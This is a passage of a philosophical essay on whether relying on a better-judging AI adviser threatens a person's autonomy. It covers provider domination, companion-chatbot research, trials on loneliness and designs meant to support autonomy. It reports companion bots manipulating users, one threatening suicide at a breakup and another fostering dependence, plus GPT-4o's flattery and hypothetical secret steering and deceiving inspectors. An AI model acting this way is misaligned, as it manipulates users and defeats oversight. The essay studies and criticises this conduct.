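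Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, goes further and treats the power to mould people's thoughts as a form of domination. His main cases are advertising and social media algorithms, which shape what users see for the benefit of the companies that run them, while users have little power in return. His claim is more convincing if it is limited to influence that people cannot trace or hold anyone to account for, since good teachers also shape how their students think without dominating them. On that reading, Lena's adviser is a worse threat than an advertisement, because she knows that advertisers want to sell her something but may not be able to trace how the adviser influences her.

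### When the adviser can spend her money

Assistants on sale in 2026 can spend money and send messages through accounts that their users connect. An adviser with this access can act without first changing Lena's mind. It can spend the cello money on cedar while she is asleep, or write to the teacher in her name to cancel a lesson, and the teacher may have given her place away before Lena sees the message. These powers affect her control over her own affairs and her communication with other people, which Pettit counts among the basic liberties. Maas argues in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* that even seemingly innocent AI systems can dominate people, because basic liberties increasingly depend on them.

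The AI does not automatically dominate Lena when she gives it access. Hamilton repeats Pettit's example of an alcoholic who thanks someone for locking the drinks cupboard. Lena might similarly tell the AI to make her wait a week before any large purchase. If she then tried to buy a cello on impulse, the AI would interfere, but at her request and under a rule she could change. It would dominate her if it could make such rules itself or refuse to drop them.

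The amount at stake matters too. She may lose a little money if the AI can spend £50 a week without asking, but she has no reason to fear the AI, and Pettit allows that people do not need protection against trivial penalties. If it can spend £20,000, she has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Asking for her approval first would help if she reads the requests, but if she approves forty a day without looking, she has control only in name.

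### The company behind the adviser

Lena could set all these limits and still depend on the provider to enforce them. In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Lange (2026) argues that philosophers have focused too much on whether an AI could be a friend and too little on who controls it. The company that runs an AI companion is a third party to conversations that seem to involve only the user and the AI.

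Users have discovered this when companies released updates. In February 2023 the company Luka removed sexually explicit roleplay from Replika, its companion app. People who had talked to the same companion for months or years found it cold and distant, and some described it as a different person. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and ChatGPT suddenly became much more flattering, praising people uncritically and validating harmful ideas. OpenAI admitted the model was too sycophantic and reversed the update within days. In both cases the company changed how the AI behaved in conversations already under way, and users could do nothing within the conversation to prevent it.

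Lange thinks that the norms of personal relationships, such as commitment and reconciliation, presuppose three conditions:

- Independence: what each party contributes comes from within the relationship, not from an outsider's specifications.
- Non-control: no outsider can decide at will how either party behaves in it.
- Non-substitutability: no outsider can replace or remake either party while the relationship formally continues.

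Two friends normally meet all three conditions. Their upbringing shaped them, but each now has a character that persists under pressure and can surprise the other. An employer can tell one of them when to work but can't rewrite her personality. An AI companion meets none of the conditions. The company sets its tone and limits, can change them without its consent, and can replace it with a new model that inherits the old conversations. The AI's replies vary by chance, but this doesn't make it independent, because the company sets the range within which they vary.

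Parents who hire a nanny may look like a counterexample, since they set the terms of her relationship with the child from outside it. Lange replies that they control her duties but not her temperament, so if they want a warmer nanny, they have to hire someone else. A harder case might be a legal guardian who decides which psychiatric drugs a patient takes, and so affects how the patient treats his friends. But a guardian has much less complete control than a provider, and we expect the guardian to answer to a court for how he uses it.

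Lange calls the company's power "unilateral relationship revision power", meaning that the company can change how the AI behaves, but the user cannot hold the company to account within the relationship. He compares this to Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano feeds Christian the words that win Roxane's love. Even if Roxane knew this, she could not hold Christian answerable for words that weren't his, and speaking to Christian would not reach Cyrano.

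Lange thinks it is wrong, though not always wrong on balance, to encourage people to expect a personal relationship while keeping a power that prevents the relationship from meeting those expectations. Suppose a financial firm designs every detail of how its advisers win clients' trust, but can reassign an adviser or change their script at any time. Lange thinks the firm owes its clients something even if its contract says otherwise, and that a fair refund would still leave something objectionable about the design.

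Lena's situation could easily resemble this. If the AI says that it looks forward to seeing her next boat, nobody in the conversation has made a binding commitment. She has confided her quarrels and fears to it, but the provider decides what happens to that information. If an update hurts her, the new version cannot apologise for a decision it did not make. Lange's argument applies to assistants with long memories that people come to depend on, and a weaker version applies to general-purpose systems whose makers can foresee such use and let it continue.

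Lange distinguishes this wrong from domination. He says that a provider with the same power that did nothing to encourage expectations of friendship would still dominate the user, but would not commit the wrong he describes. His claim about domination seems too quick. A café that changes its menu removes options its customers liked without dominating them. To dominate Lena, the provider needs power over her choices, not only over its own product.

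Lena's trust in the AI gives its provider the power to misrepresent her options. Suppose a timber merchant pays the provider to make the AI's advice slightly more favourable to boats. The new advice would come from the adviser she has trusted for six years, so she would have no reason to suspect it. The café cannot use its menu to change what its customers believe about how to live, but the provider can secretly use the AI to change what Lena believes about it. The provider has this power even if it never takes the merchant's money.

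### Who is Lena's master?

Pettit holds that only agents can dominate, but companies are agents. Lovett and Pettit (2019) explain in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that a corporation organises its members so that it forms fairly consistent judgments and purposes and acts on them over time. The provider also knows that it can alter the adviser. It may never have heard of Lena, but it can still dominate her, just as a landlord who can evict every tenant in a large estate can dominate them without knowing their names.

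It is less clear whether the AI itself could be her master. Hamilton reports Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's view that algorithms do not have wills and so cannot dominate anyone, though a badly supervised algorithm may transmit its makers' will. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, suggests we decide by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to see an AI as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives and control what it does. A spam filter probably doesn't qualify. It is much easier to understand an AI as an agent if it plans Lena's month, notices that she has changed her mind and finds another way to get the hull finished.

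If the AI is an agent, Lena may have two masters, the AI and its provider. An absent lord can dismiss his steward at any time, but the steward decides from day to day which tenants may graze their sheep, so the tenants are subject to both. Likewise, the provider can replace the AI but cannot review every purchase it makes for every user. If the AI is not an agent, the provider is Lena's only master and the AI is its instrument.

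The provider's power over the AI would not by itself stop the AI from dominating her. Lovett and Pettit note that republicans disagree about who must control a power for it to stop being domination. Some think the person subject to the power must control it, at least indirectly, while others accept control by suitable laws or by allies who make common cause with her. A provider that is allowed but not required to stop the AI from spending her savings satisfies neither view.

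Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit answers in his 2026 paper, thinks we should chiefly object to being another person's inferior, and that only individual human beings can stand in this relation. If so, neither an AI nor a company could be Lena's superior in the sense that matters most to him, though the people who run the company might be. This would remove one reason to resent the AI. But the timber merchant's scheme would threaten her control of her life just as much if no human being ranked above her, so Pettit's complaint fits her case better.

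### Leaving, owning and regulating

Lena would be safer if she could leave easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Lovett's earlier view that someone who can easily leave a relationship depends on it too little to be dominated. If Lena could take her records to another provider in an afternoon, and the new adviser were nearly as accurate, she could treat a threat from her present one as a nuisance.

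Exit, however, protects Lena only if she notices that something is wrong, and she might never notice that a merchant had paid for her enthusiasm. And if every provider keeps the same powers, leaving one master only puts her under another. Nineteenth-century labour republicans made this complaint about workers who could leave any employer but had to work for somebody. Lena is better off than those workers if she could manage without an adviser, which depends on whether she has kept up her own judgment.

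Owning the adviser would solve more of the problem. Lange says the power he describes is absent when a companion runs on the user's own equipment and she controls its basic character, because no outsider can revise it. If Lena had a copy of the AI in her workshop, the provider couldn't change it overnight or switch it off. But she might have to accept a less accurate adviser, and unless she could inspect it, she would still have to trust whoever trained it. And if the AI could lock her out of her accounts, it would itself still have power over her.

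The law can protect her without requiring her to run anything. It could forbid secret steering, require notice of major changes and give her a quick way to recover her money. Lange's own proposals include independent review of updates. Such rules deter abuse by making it unprofitable. Suppose secret steering would earn the provider £40 per user, and inspectors would catch it one time in ten. A fine of £100 per user would cost the provider £10 on average, so steering would still be profitable. The fine would have to exceed £400 to make steering lose money. Lovett and Pettit accept that no protection is complete, but ask for enough that a person can look the powerful in the eye without fear. Lena could apply this test by asking whether fear of losing her adviser would make her hesitate to criticise the provider in a newspaper.

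A promise in the provider's own policy is not enough to protect Lena from domination, since the provider can rewrite it. Lovett argues that public, reliably enforced rules reduce domination even when the people they protect had no say in them. Pettit also wants citizens to control the government that makes the rules, because otherwise the state would dominate Lena instead of the provider. Hamilton warns that technology companies operate across borders and change their products faster than states can regulate them. This is a reason to doubt that the law will protect Lena soon, but it doesn't show that the law can't protect her.

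Law may be less effective against the AI's own power. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that people can contest a power only if they can tell when it is interfering arbitrarily, which requires roughly comparable intelligence. Rost applies this to a superintelligence with authority to govern, and concludes that better institutions would not end domination if the gap were vast and permanent. Lena's adviser is right 90% of the time and she is right 70% of the time, so their gap is much smaller. An inspector with access to the adviser's records could compare what it told her with what it told the provider's engineers. But if the AI could deceive the inspector as easily as it could deceive Lena, a fine for lying would not deter anyone.

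## Does it matter whether she has other people to talk to?

Friends, family and colleagues, as well as inspectors, could notice that the AI was misleading Lena. Her sister might wonder why she had stopped mentioning the cello, or a builder at the yard might ask why she always bought cedar from the same merchant. If Lena talked about her life only with the AI, nobody would know enough about it to ask such questions.

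### How relationships sustain autonomy

Relational theorists think other people do much more than catch mistakes. Annette Baier calls people "second persons" because she thinks we become persons through others. Children depend for years on people who talk to them, and they learn to respond to "you" before they can speak for themselves as "I". Jennifer Nedelsky similarly suggests modeling autonomy on child-rearing instead of property, which makes freedom look like the ability to keep others out. A child becomes able to run her own life because she can depend on her parents, and Nedelsky thinks adults can lose this ability if their relationships stop supporting it.

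In her work on friendship, Marilyn Friedman explains what adults continue to gain from their friends. A friend has lived a different life and cares about different things. Someone who trusts her friend will take the friend's view of a situation seriously, even when she would have dismissed the same view from a stranger. Friedman also warns that relationships can hold people back, and that a woman who begins to think for herself may have to leave some of them.

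On these accounts, other people develop a person's judgement, recognise her as entitled to decide, and offer standpoints from which she can criticise her aims. These are causal claims, so we can ask whether something other than a group of people could do the same things.

One superior adviser could do much to build Lena's skills. It could ask her to predict how she will feel about a project, later remind her of her prediction, and discuss why she was wrong, which few friends would have the patience to do. But it would give her little practice at noticing what someone else needs before they ask, because it has no needs of its own. Leuenberger worries in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* that people who get used to company that requires no empathy may bring the habit to their human relationships.

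The AI can also recognise Lena as entitled to decide. This recognition still counts even though the AI would treat any user the same way, just as a court that hears everybody's case still gives each person her due. Its respect might help her keep her confidence among people who belittle her. But it cannot make those people accept her refusals, and on Westlund's view a refusal needs their recognition to have its proper effect.

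Offering standpoints is the hardest job for one adviser to do alone. The AI can describe how a nurse or a monk would see six years of boatbuilding, perhaps better than they could. But it chooses which critics to present, and if it has overlooked something about Lena's life, the critics it invents will probably overlook it too.

The AI also depends on Lena for information. Leuenberger points out that an AI companion knows only what the user chooses to share, and can't watch what she does or talk to others about it, so it is poorly placed to correct her self-deception. Lena's sister may have seen her come home furious on days that Lena later described to the AI as wonderful. Leuenberger is discussing friendship and romance apps, and an adviser that manages Lena's calendar and money would see more. Leuenberger also thinks people may find it easier to tell an AI about embarrassing experiences,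 so the AI may know some things that the sister doesn't, which is a reason for Lena to have both.

### Hermits, marriages and mentors

Some familiar lives suggest that someone who talks only to the AI about how to live could remain autonomous, even if the AI cannot do all three jobs.

A man might move to a remote island at fifty and speak to nobody for ten years. Other people taught him to judge, but he now decides for himself when to fish, what to read and whether to stay. If autonomy by definition required several close relationships, he would have lost it on the day he left, although he makes decisions just as he did before. A theorist could require only that he be able to return to other people. That is more plausible, but Lena meets this condition as long as she has a sister she can call.

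The hermit shows that a person can govern himself without company, but because he relies on nobody, his case doesn't show that relying on a single adviser is harmless. A closer comparison is a couple who have been married for forty years and discuss everything important only with each other. Many such people seem to run their own lives perfectly well. Each spouse is right about as often as the other, so neither has a general reason to defer to the other. Each also spends the day among other people and brings home what they think, so the couple hear views besides their own.

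Marriages can also show how relying on only one person goes wrong. If a friend had told the physician's wife in Benson's example that she seemed sane, she might have had a reason to doubt her husband's diagnosis, and his error would have done less damage.

A single mentor resembles Lena's adviser more than a spouse does, because a mentor is a better judge than the person he advises. An apprentice may learn boatbuilding from one master for seven years and follow almost all his advice. This seldom threatens her autonomy, because he advises her about boats and not about whom to marry, and both of them expect her to leave. A guru who directs every part of his followers' lives, with no end in sight, is much more worrying. Lena's AI also advises her on every part of her life indefinitely, though it doesn't demand obedience.

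Exclusive reliance therefore makes failures of autonomy harder to notice and repair, though it is not itself such a failure. The risk is greatest when the adviser has much better judgment than the person relying on it, covers the whole of her life, and is the only adviser she trusts. All three conditions would hold for Lena if she stopped going to the boatyard.

### Would more AI advisers help?

Lena might try to solve the problem by consulting three AI advisers and following the majority. Suppose each is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, all three are right 72.9% of the time and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. But if all three share one model's errors, the majority is right only 90% of the time.

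Real advisers would probably fall in between. In the middle row below, each adviser makes ten mistakes in a hundred answers. Six come from something that misleads all three advisers at once, and the other four are its own.

| Errors | Majority is right | All three agree | Right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 97.2% | 73% | 99.9% |
| Six in ten shared | 93.5% | 89% | 93% |
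| All shared | 90% | 100% | 90% |

Three advisers who share errors agree more often, so they may seem more reliable than three who don't. If Lena's advisers all told her to keep building boats, she might feel almost certain when she should be only 90% or 93% sure. How often they disagree gives her some evidence of whether they share errors. If their errors were independent, at least one would dissent on about 27 questions in a hundred. If none ever does, she learns no more from all three than she would from one.

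Advisers from different companies could share errors because they learned from much of the same text, or because the companies rewarded similar answers in training. Lena could also cause shared errors by giving all three advisers the same notes about her life. If the notes leave out how lonely she was when she took up boats, all three will miss it, though they may still sound different. For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who had moved a companion's personality from one AI platform to another. The interviewees described Anthropic's Claude as "nice" and compared Grok models to a "frat-boy", but these differences in manner do not show that two models would judge Lena's choices differently.

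Lena's friends are worse forecasters than the AI, but they may make different mistakes. Suppose three friends are each right 70% of the time about what she will value. Their majority would be right only 78% of the time, so she should not replace the AI with their vote. But if everyone's errors are independent, all three friends would contradict the AI on about six questions in a hundred, and they would be right on 59% of those. Friends who discuss Lena with one another share errors, so the true figure may be lower than 59%.

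A viewpoint also includes a sense of which questions to ask. Three advisers with independent errors could all correctly predict that Lena will still enjoy boats next year without asking whether anyone needs them. A neighbour who cares for her elderly father might ask that first, because caring for him has made the question hard to ignore. AI advisers with different concerns could raise such questions too, but Lena would have to choose them for those concerns as well as for their accuracy.

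### What happens with companion chatbots

Researchers have not yet studied people who discuss their lives only with a superior adviser. The closest evidence is about people who use a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, and it is more useful for understanding attachment than good advice.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, read 114 transcripts that 110 adults donated from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, leaving out those that were purely role-play. They looked for 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance and found at least one in 63.2% of the transcripts. The figure is less alarming than it sounds because the most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a real companion, for instance by asking about its life as a spy.

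Behaviours more like exclusive reliance were much rarer. In 13 transcripts, users gave the AI authority over emotional judgments, such as whether they were overthinking a relationship problem. In five, they treated it as uniquely able to meet their needs, and in five they suggested that they had no need to talk to others. The researchers saw signs of harm in 10.5% of transcripts, including two in which a user's trust in her own judgment suffered. But half of the chat histories with usable dates covered less than three hours, too short to show anyone drifting away from their friends.

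Some AI companions discourage their users from leaving. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with an AI as young adults, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. One companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to break up with it. Another told a user that going out to talk to people might be good for her, but added, "But until then, you always have me." The researchers recruited participants online and contacted some because they had posted about their relationships, so the interviews can't establish how often companions behave this way.

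Lena's AI could leave her with fewer people to talk to by giving good advice, even though it does not beg or threaten. If it correctly predicts that she will find most parties dull, and she stays home each time, she avoids many dull evenings but also misses the few people who might have changed her mind about something.

Lee and colleagues studied romantic relationships with general-purpose chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, using 41,867 Reddit posts and comments, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. None of the interviewees had set out to find a partner, and some had begun by asking for help with job applications. Many then took considerable control, writing instructions for the companion's behaviour and keeping records to restore its personality after an update. Others thought it disrespectful to steer a companion and wanted it to define itself. Survey respondents rated the company as having about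 as much influence on the relationship as the companion did.

Several of the people interviewed also had human partners, and some said the AI had helped them be more sociable. People who volunteer to discuss an AI partner may be unusually happy with it, but their accounts are some evidence that attachment to an AI doesn't have to replace human relationships.

### What randomized trials have found

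Interviews cannot show what these people's lives would have been like without the AI. A randomized trial assigns people by chance to talk to an AI or not, so differences between the groups are easier to attribute to the AI.

A conversation with a chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a while. The magazine Knowledge at Wharton describes experiments from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024). Talking to a warm and empathetic chatbot for 15 minutes reduced participants' loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. People who talked to such a chatbot every day for a week also reported feeling better.

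Trials lasting two weeks or more have been less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester university students each spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared using Replika with playing word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that this trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika. With so few participants, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

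In a much larger French trial for *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days, while the other group carried on as usual. Talking to the AI made people lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, and they ate more dinners alone. According to Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026), the trial had 12,365 participants, and the AI group enjoyed the conversations but spent less time with friends and family.

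Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did the reverse and took AI away. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked the main services in their browsers. Most participants used AI chiefly for practical tasks. Those who gave it up for two weeks became slightly less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Some described asking relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI.

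Two weeks after the experiment, the people who had abstained for longer were still less lonely, and they also reported feeling more competent and more autonomous. But the questionnaire measured feelings of autonomy, and a contented Deferential Wife might score well on it too. Participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers got similar results when they adjusted for the dropouts, though this can't fully make up for the missing answers.

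Other trials measured dependence. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's internal activity to make it warmer and more personal for some participants and colder for others. On a 100-point scale, the warmer versions made people about six points sadder when conversations ended and nearly three points more reliant on the AI. Reliance included acting on its advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. People found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging at first but only 4 points more by the twentieth session, even though they had grown more attached to the AI.

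The topic of conversation had a larger effect on reliance than the AI's warmth did. People assigned to discuss personal and emotional matters scored almost nine points higher on reliance than people who discussed politics. Lena has been discussing personal matters with her AI for six years.

Even if she keeps seeing other people, she may find it less satisfying. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal matters with an AI that affirmed their views, and others with a neutral AI. By the end, people with the affirming AI were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent no less time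 with others. The difference is slight, but it suggests that we couldn't tell from how often Lena visits the boatyard whether she still listens to anyone there.

### Which comes first, isolation or reliance?

The French trial is good evidence that using AI for personal conversation can cause some isolation. The people asked to talk to the AI were chosen at random, so the extra dinners eaten alone cannot be explained by lonely people choosing to use it. Zhao and colleagues' trial supports the same conclusion from the other direction.

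Isolation may also cause reliance, but this is harder to test because researchers cannot ethically isolate people. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who scored lower on a broad measure of social connection went on to use chatbots more for company, but this use did not significantly predict lower scores later. It did predict greater emotional isolation later, as measured by a single question. The researchers urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

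*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were most involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. The researchers suggest that the chatbots displaced human company. But they measured time with people only in the second survey, so it is equally possible that some participants lost touch with friends first, then turned to the chatbot.

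The effect may also vary from person to person. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AI and proposed in *The AI Amplifier Effect* that the AI intensifies whatever emotional state the user is already in. This could help explain why some people become more sociable and others withdraw, though interviews alone cannot establish it.

Isolation and reliance can probably each cause the other. A lonely person might talk to an AI more, see her friends less as a result, and then have more reason to talk to the AI. But the trials lasted four weeks at most and usually found small effects, and the year-long surveys cannot separate cause from effect. These studies don't show whether such a cycle would continue for years, fade as the novelty wore off, or end with someone relying on the AI alone.

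Lena could check her old calendars to see whether she stopped meeting friends before or after she began talking to the AI every day. Even then, she might not know whether one change caused the other, because a third event, such as moving to a new town, could have caused both.

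## Can an adviser be built that supports autonomy?

Lena can seal forecasts and search old calendars by herself, but her AI's designers could make it easier for her to keep governing her own life. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to do this, but most support one or two conditions of autonomy and do little for the rest.

### Pointing at the window

In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) distinguish two ways of learning from someone. Sonja is deciding whether to go for a walk. Rahij can tell her that it is raining, or point at the window and let her see for herself. She learns the same fact either way. If she later discovers that Rahij is unreliable, she loses her reason to believe it was raining only if she took his word for it.

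Landes and colleagues apply this distinction to AI systems that give moral advice. An authority machine tells its user what to do and encourages her to do it. An inspiration machine gives her something to think about and leaves the conclusion to her. They prefer inspiration machines because someone who understands why an act is wrong can deal with new cases and will keep this understanding if the machine stops working. They consider the most promising design to be a Socratic adviser proposed by Lara and Deckers, which would supply facts, point out contradictions and ask questions such as "What makes you think that?"

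An adviser can ask questions without being Socratic. "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" is close to a command, while a flat assertion can prompt thought in someone who treats it as a claim to test. The user's attitude therefore matters as much as the wording. Sonja laughs when Rahij asks whether she ran the right statistical tests, because he always makes that joke, but she checks her work when a colleague trained in statistics asks the same question. An adviser needs enough credibility to make people think, but not so much that they accept whatever it says. Lena's AI may already have too much. After six years of getting good forecasts from it, she could hear "Have you considered the cello?" as a prediction that she would love it.

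This proposal mainly serves reflection. It also helps with answerability, since Lena can more easily defend reasons she worked out herself. But the argument is about morality, where these philosophers care more about a person's motives than about whether she happens to do the right thing. It applies less well to practical questions, such as which glue Lena should use.

### Warnings, separate jobs and friction

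In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) consider people who use AI to help make decisions in a particular domain, such as medicine or finance. They want to protect these users' competence and authenticity, the two kinds of condition for autonomy that Christman distinguishes.

An AI adviser threatens people's competence because they cannot easily tell when it is likely to be wrong. Buijsman and colleagues report that popular techniques for explaining an AI's outputs have not made users better at accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. They suggest warnings instead, for example when a case differs greatly from the data the AI learned from. Lena's AI could warn her that its record covers predictions about next year but not about the next decade.

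They also recommend giving the person and the AI separate jobs. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI examined the scans independently, and either could send a patient for further tests. The arrangement caught more cancers and saved work, and the radiologist still practised the whole task. By contrast, when consultants had a language model write the first draft of a report, the quality of their problem-solving fell by 23%. Lena would do better to plan her own year and then compare her plan with the AI's than to correct a plan the AI had written. Where people and AI must share a task, Buijsman and colleagues suggest regular practice without the AI, like pilots' training.

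The threat to authenticity is that people's values may shift without their noticing. In one experiment, people wrote about social media with the help of an AI that favoured one side. Only 10% detected the bias when it matched their own opinion, and 30% when it did not. Buijsman and colleagues propose "positive friction", meaning small obstacles that make users stop and reflect. Once a year, the AI might remind Lena what she cared about in the first year, according to her own statements then, and ask what she thinks of the change. That would help her apply Christman's test of alienation.

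They also want AI systems to adapt to each user's values, so that users do not drift towards the values built into the system. This could conflict with friction, because an AI that adapts closely to Lena's values gives her less to disagree with. They accept that researchers still need to test whether warnings and friction work.

### What the provider owes her

Other proposals concern the user's relationship with her assistant and with the company behind it. In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) take four values from human relationships (benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care) and ask how an AI assistant could violate each. They aim to identify minimum standards, not to describe the ideal relationship.

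They worry that assistants that agree with everything could undermine flourishing. A person whose assistant never contradicts her has few chances to notice her mistakes, and may come to expect the same agreement from people. To protect autonomy, they say developers should not design assistants to create emotional dependence, for instance by having them say they missed the user. They say developers should also test for unintended dependence, and find ways for users to control an assistant's decisions without having to answer too many requests for consent. One model is shared decision-making in medicine, where the doctor contributes medical knowledge and the patient contributes knowledge of her own circumstances and values. Relational theories of autonomy helped to inspire this approach.

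Manzini and colleagues illustrate care with a visually impaired man who doesn't sign up for help with getting around the city because his AI assistant already guides him. If the company then withdraws the assistant, he has neither. They think that developers who let people become this dependent take on a duty to protect them from harm when a service ends. This duty supports practical control, since Lena could lose her workshop if an AI that manages her affairs were suddenly withdrawn.

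Lange thinks providers should not invite users into a relationship that only the provider can rewrite, and adds three constraints. A provider should not let its AI say "I'll always be here for you" unless the provider will honor that promise. It should keep its commercial interests separate from decisions about how the AI behaves, for example by limiting how it profits from what users confide. And it should either help users cope with changes, by letting them take their conversation history elsewhere or postpone an update that alters the AI's personality, or avoid suggesting that the AI will stay the same. These constraints mainly serve freedom from domination, though Lange concedes that they reduce the provider's power without removing it.

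### Why not automate the relationships too?

In *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024) argue against building an AI to supply the relationships thought to sustain autonomy, though they think machines can support autonomy in other ways. They describe a pregnant woman who is inclined to have an abortion but cannot discuss it with her conservative family and friends. A chatbot could give her information and a chance to work out what she wants, which the people around her do not.

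In another of their examples, a woman is choosing health insurance. She rates how satisfied she would be with each plan if she fell ill and if she stayed well, then weights each rating by how likely she thinks that outcome is. She puts her chance of falling ill at 20%. The last column shows the result if an adviser convinced her that it was 60%.

| Plan | Rating if ill | Rating if well | Score at 20% | Score at 60% |
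|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | 6 | 3 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Basic | 4 | 5 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| None | 0 | 10 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

With the new information, she switches from no insurance to the premium plan, although her ratings stay the same. Kempt and colleagues say this kind of help supports autonomy. They contrast it with removing some of her options or using incentives to change what the options are worth to her.

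Dividing the work this way is harder for Lena and her AI. The insurance example and the medical model both assume that a person knows her own values best, but the AI predicts what Lena will value better than she does. It can therefore help with her ratings as well as her probabilities. She still has to decide what the ratings should measure. Even if the AI is right that she would enjoy another boat more than caring for her neighbour, she has to decide how much her enjoyment should count.

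Kempt and colleagues give several reasons why machines cannot replace human relationships. One is that a machine matches a user to patterns in other people's data instead of judging her character. This objection is weak against an AI that has talked with Lena for six years and predicts her tastes well. Their other reasons are stronger: a machine has no interests of its own, and nobody can properly blame it for a mistake. Lena's sister can be hurt by what Lena decides, and Lena can be angry with her for bad advice. An AI that imitated the sister perfectly would give Lena better conversation on lonely evenings, but Lena's choices would not matter to it as they do to her sister.

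### How researchers measure support for autonomy

*Socio-Normative Trustworthiness of LLM Agents* (Ghanbari Haez, 2026) describes a benchmark, or standard set of test cases, for AI advisers. Its scenarios cover conflicts between a person's judgment and an authority's, conflicts between her interests and her obligations to others, and choices that depend on her values. Each scenario gives the user a role, such as patient or employee, and a constraint, such as time pressure. It also states what the user wants, for example "I want to decide myself but I need help thinking".

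The benchmark records whether the AI advises the user to conform, assert herself or compromise. It also scores whether the reply leaves the decision to her, offers alternatives with their trade-offs, and treats her as competent. Ghanbari Haez found that current models strongly favoured compromise. They pushed people in less powerful roles towards negotiated deference and gave people in more powerful roles more support for asserting themselves. The published summary doesn't identify the models or report scores, so we cannot tell how large this difference was. It is still worrying, because the people who most need encouragement to trust their own judgment seem to get less of it.

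*HumanAgencyBench* measures six behaviours, including whether models decline to make important life decisions. The assistants tested in 2025 gave low to moderate support for human agency. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding manipulation of users' values, so a model with a high overall score can still have a serious weakness.

Both benchmarks score what the AI writes, not its effect on the reader. An AI could offer Lena four options, remind her that the choice is hers, and still describe boatbuilding so warmly that she never considers the others. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) examine influence on users' views and try to find a defensible way to separate beneficial from harmful influence. That is closer to what Lena needs to know, but a test of her autonomy would also have to follow her for years.

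### What should Lena do with the next ten years?

Suppose Lena asks the AI this question one evening. It could reply in four ways.

| Reply | Example | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict | "Build boats for three more years, then teach." | A quick answer from a good judge | She cannot explain it to her sister |
| A verdict with reasons | "You were happiest when you showed the boy next door how to bend a plank." | A claim she can check against her memory | She may accept the first plausible reason |
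| Questions | "Which days of the past year would you live again?" | Practice, and an answer of her own | Time, and perhaps something the AI knows |
| A referral | "Ask your sister what she remembers from before the boats." | Advice from people with a stake in her life | Less accurate forecasts |

An AI that gives only a verdict would suggest more certainty than it has. Cheng and colleagues point out that questions such as whether to change careers have no universally agreed answer, and depend on a person's values and on changing circumstances. If an AI made ten one-year forecasts, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, all ten would be right only 35% of the time. A verdict meant to hold for ten years should therefore come with dates for reconsidering it.

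Adding reasons helps less than one might hope, given evidence that explanations rarely help users catch an AI's errors. But that evidence is mostly about technical explanations of an AI's outputs, and Lena can check a reason about her past against her own memory. She may remember that the boy bored her and that she was happy because the sun was out. The AI could also help her by giving its best reason against its own verdict.

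Answering questions exercises the skills of self-discovery and self-definition that Meyers describes, but whoever chooses the questions can steer the answers. "What will you build after the dinghy?" assumes that Lena will go on building. A very general question, such as what matters most to her, may not help either, since she may have asked for advice because she doesn't know. She may also never stop deliberating. Cheng and colleagues worry that an AI willing to discuss an unresolvable question indefinitely encourages people to ruminate when they could accept the uncertainty or act. After a few good questions, the AI might do better to suggest that she spend a week teaching and see how it goes.

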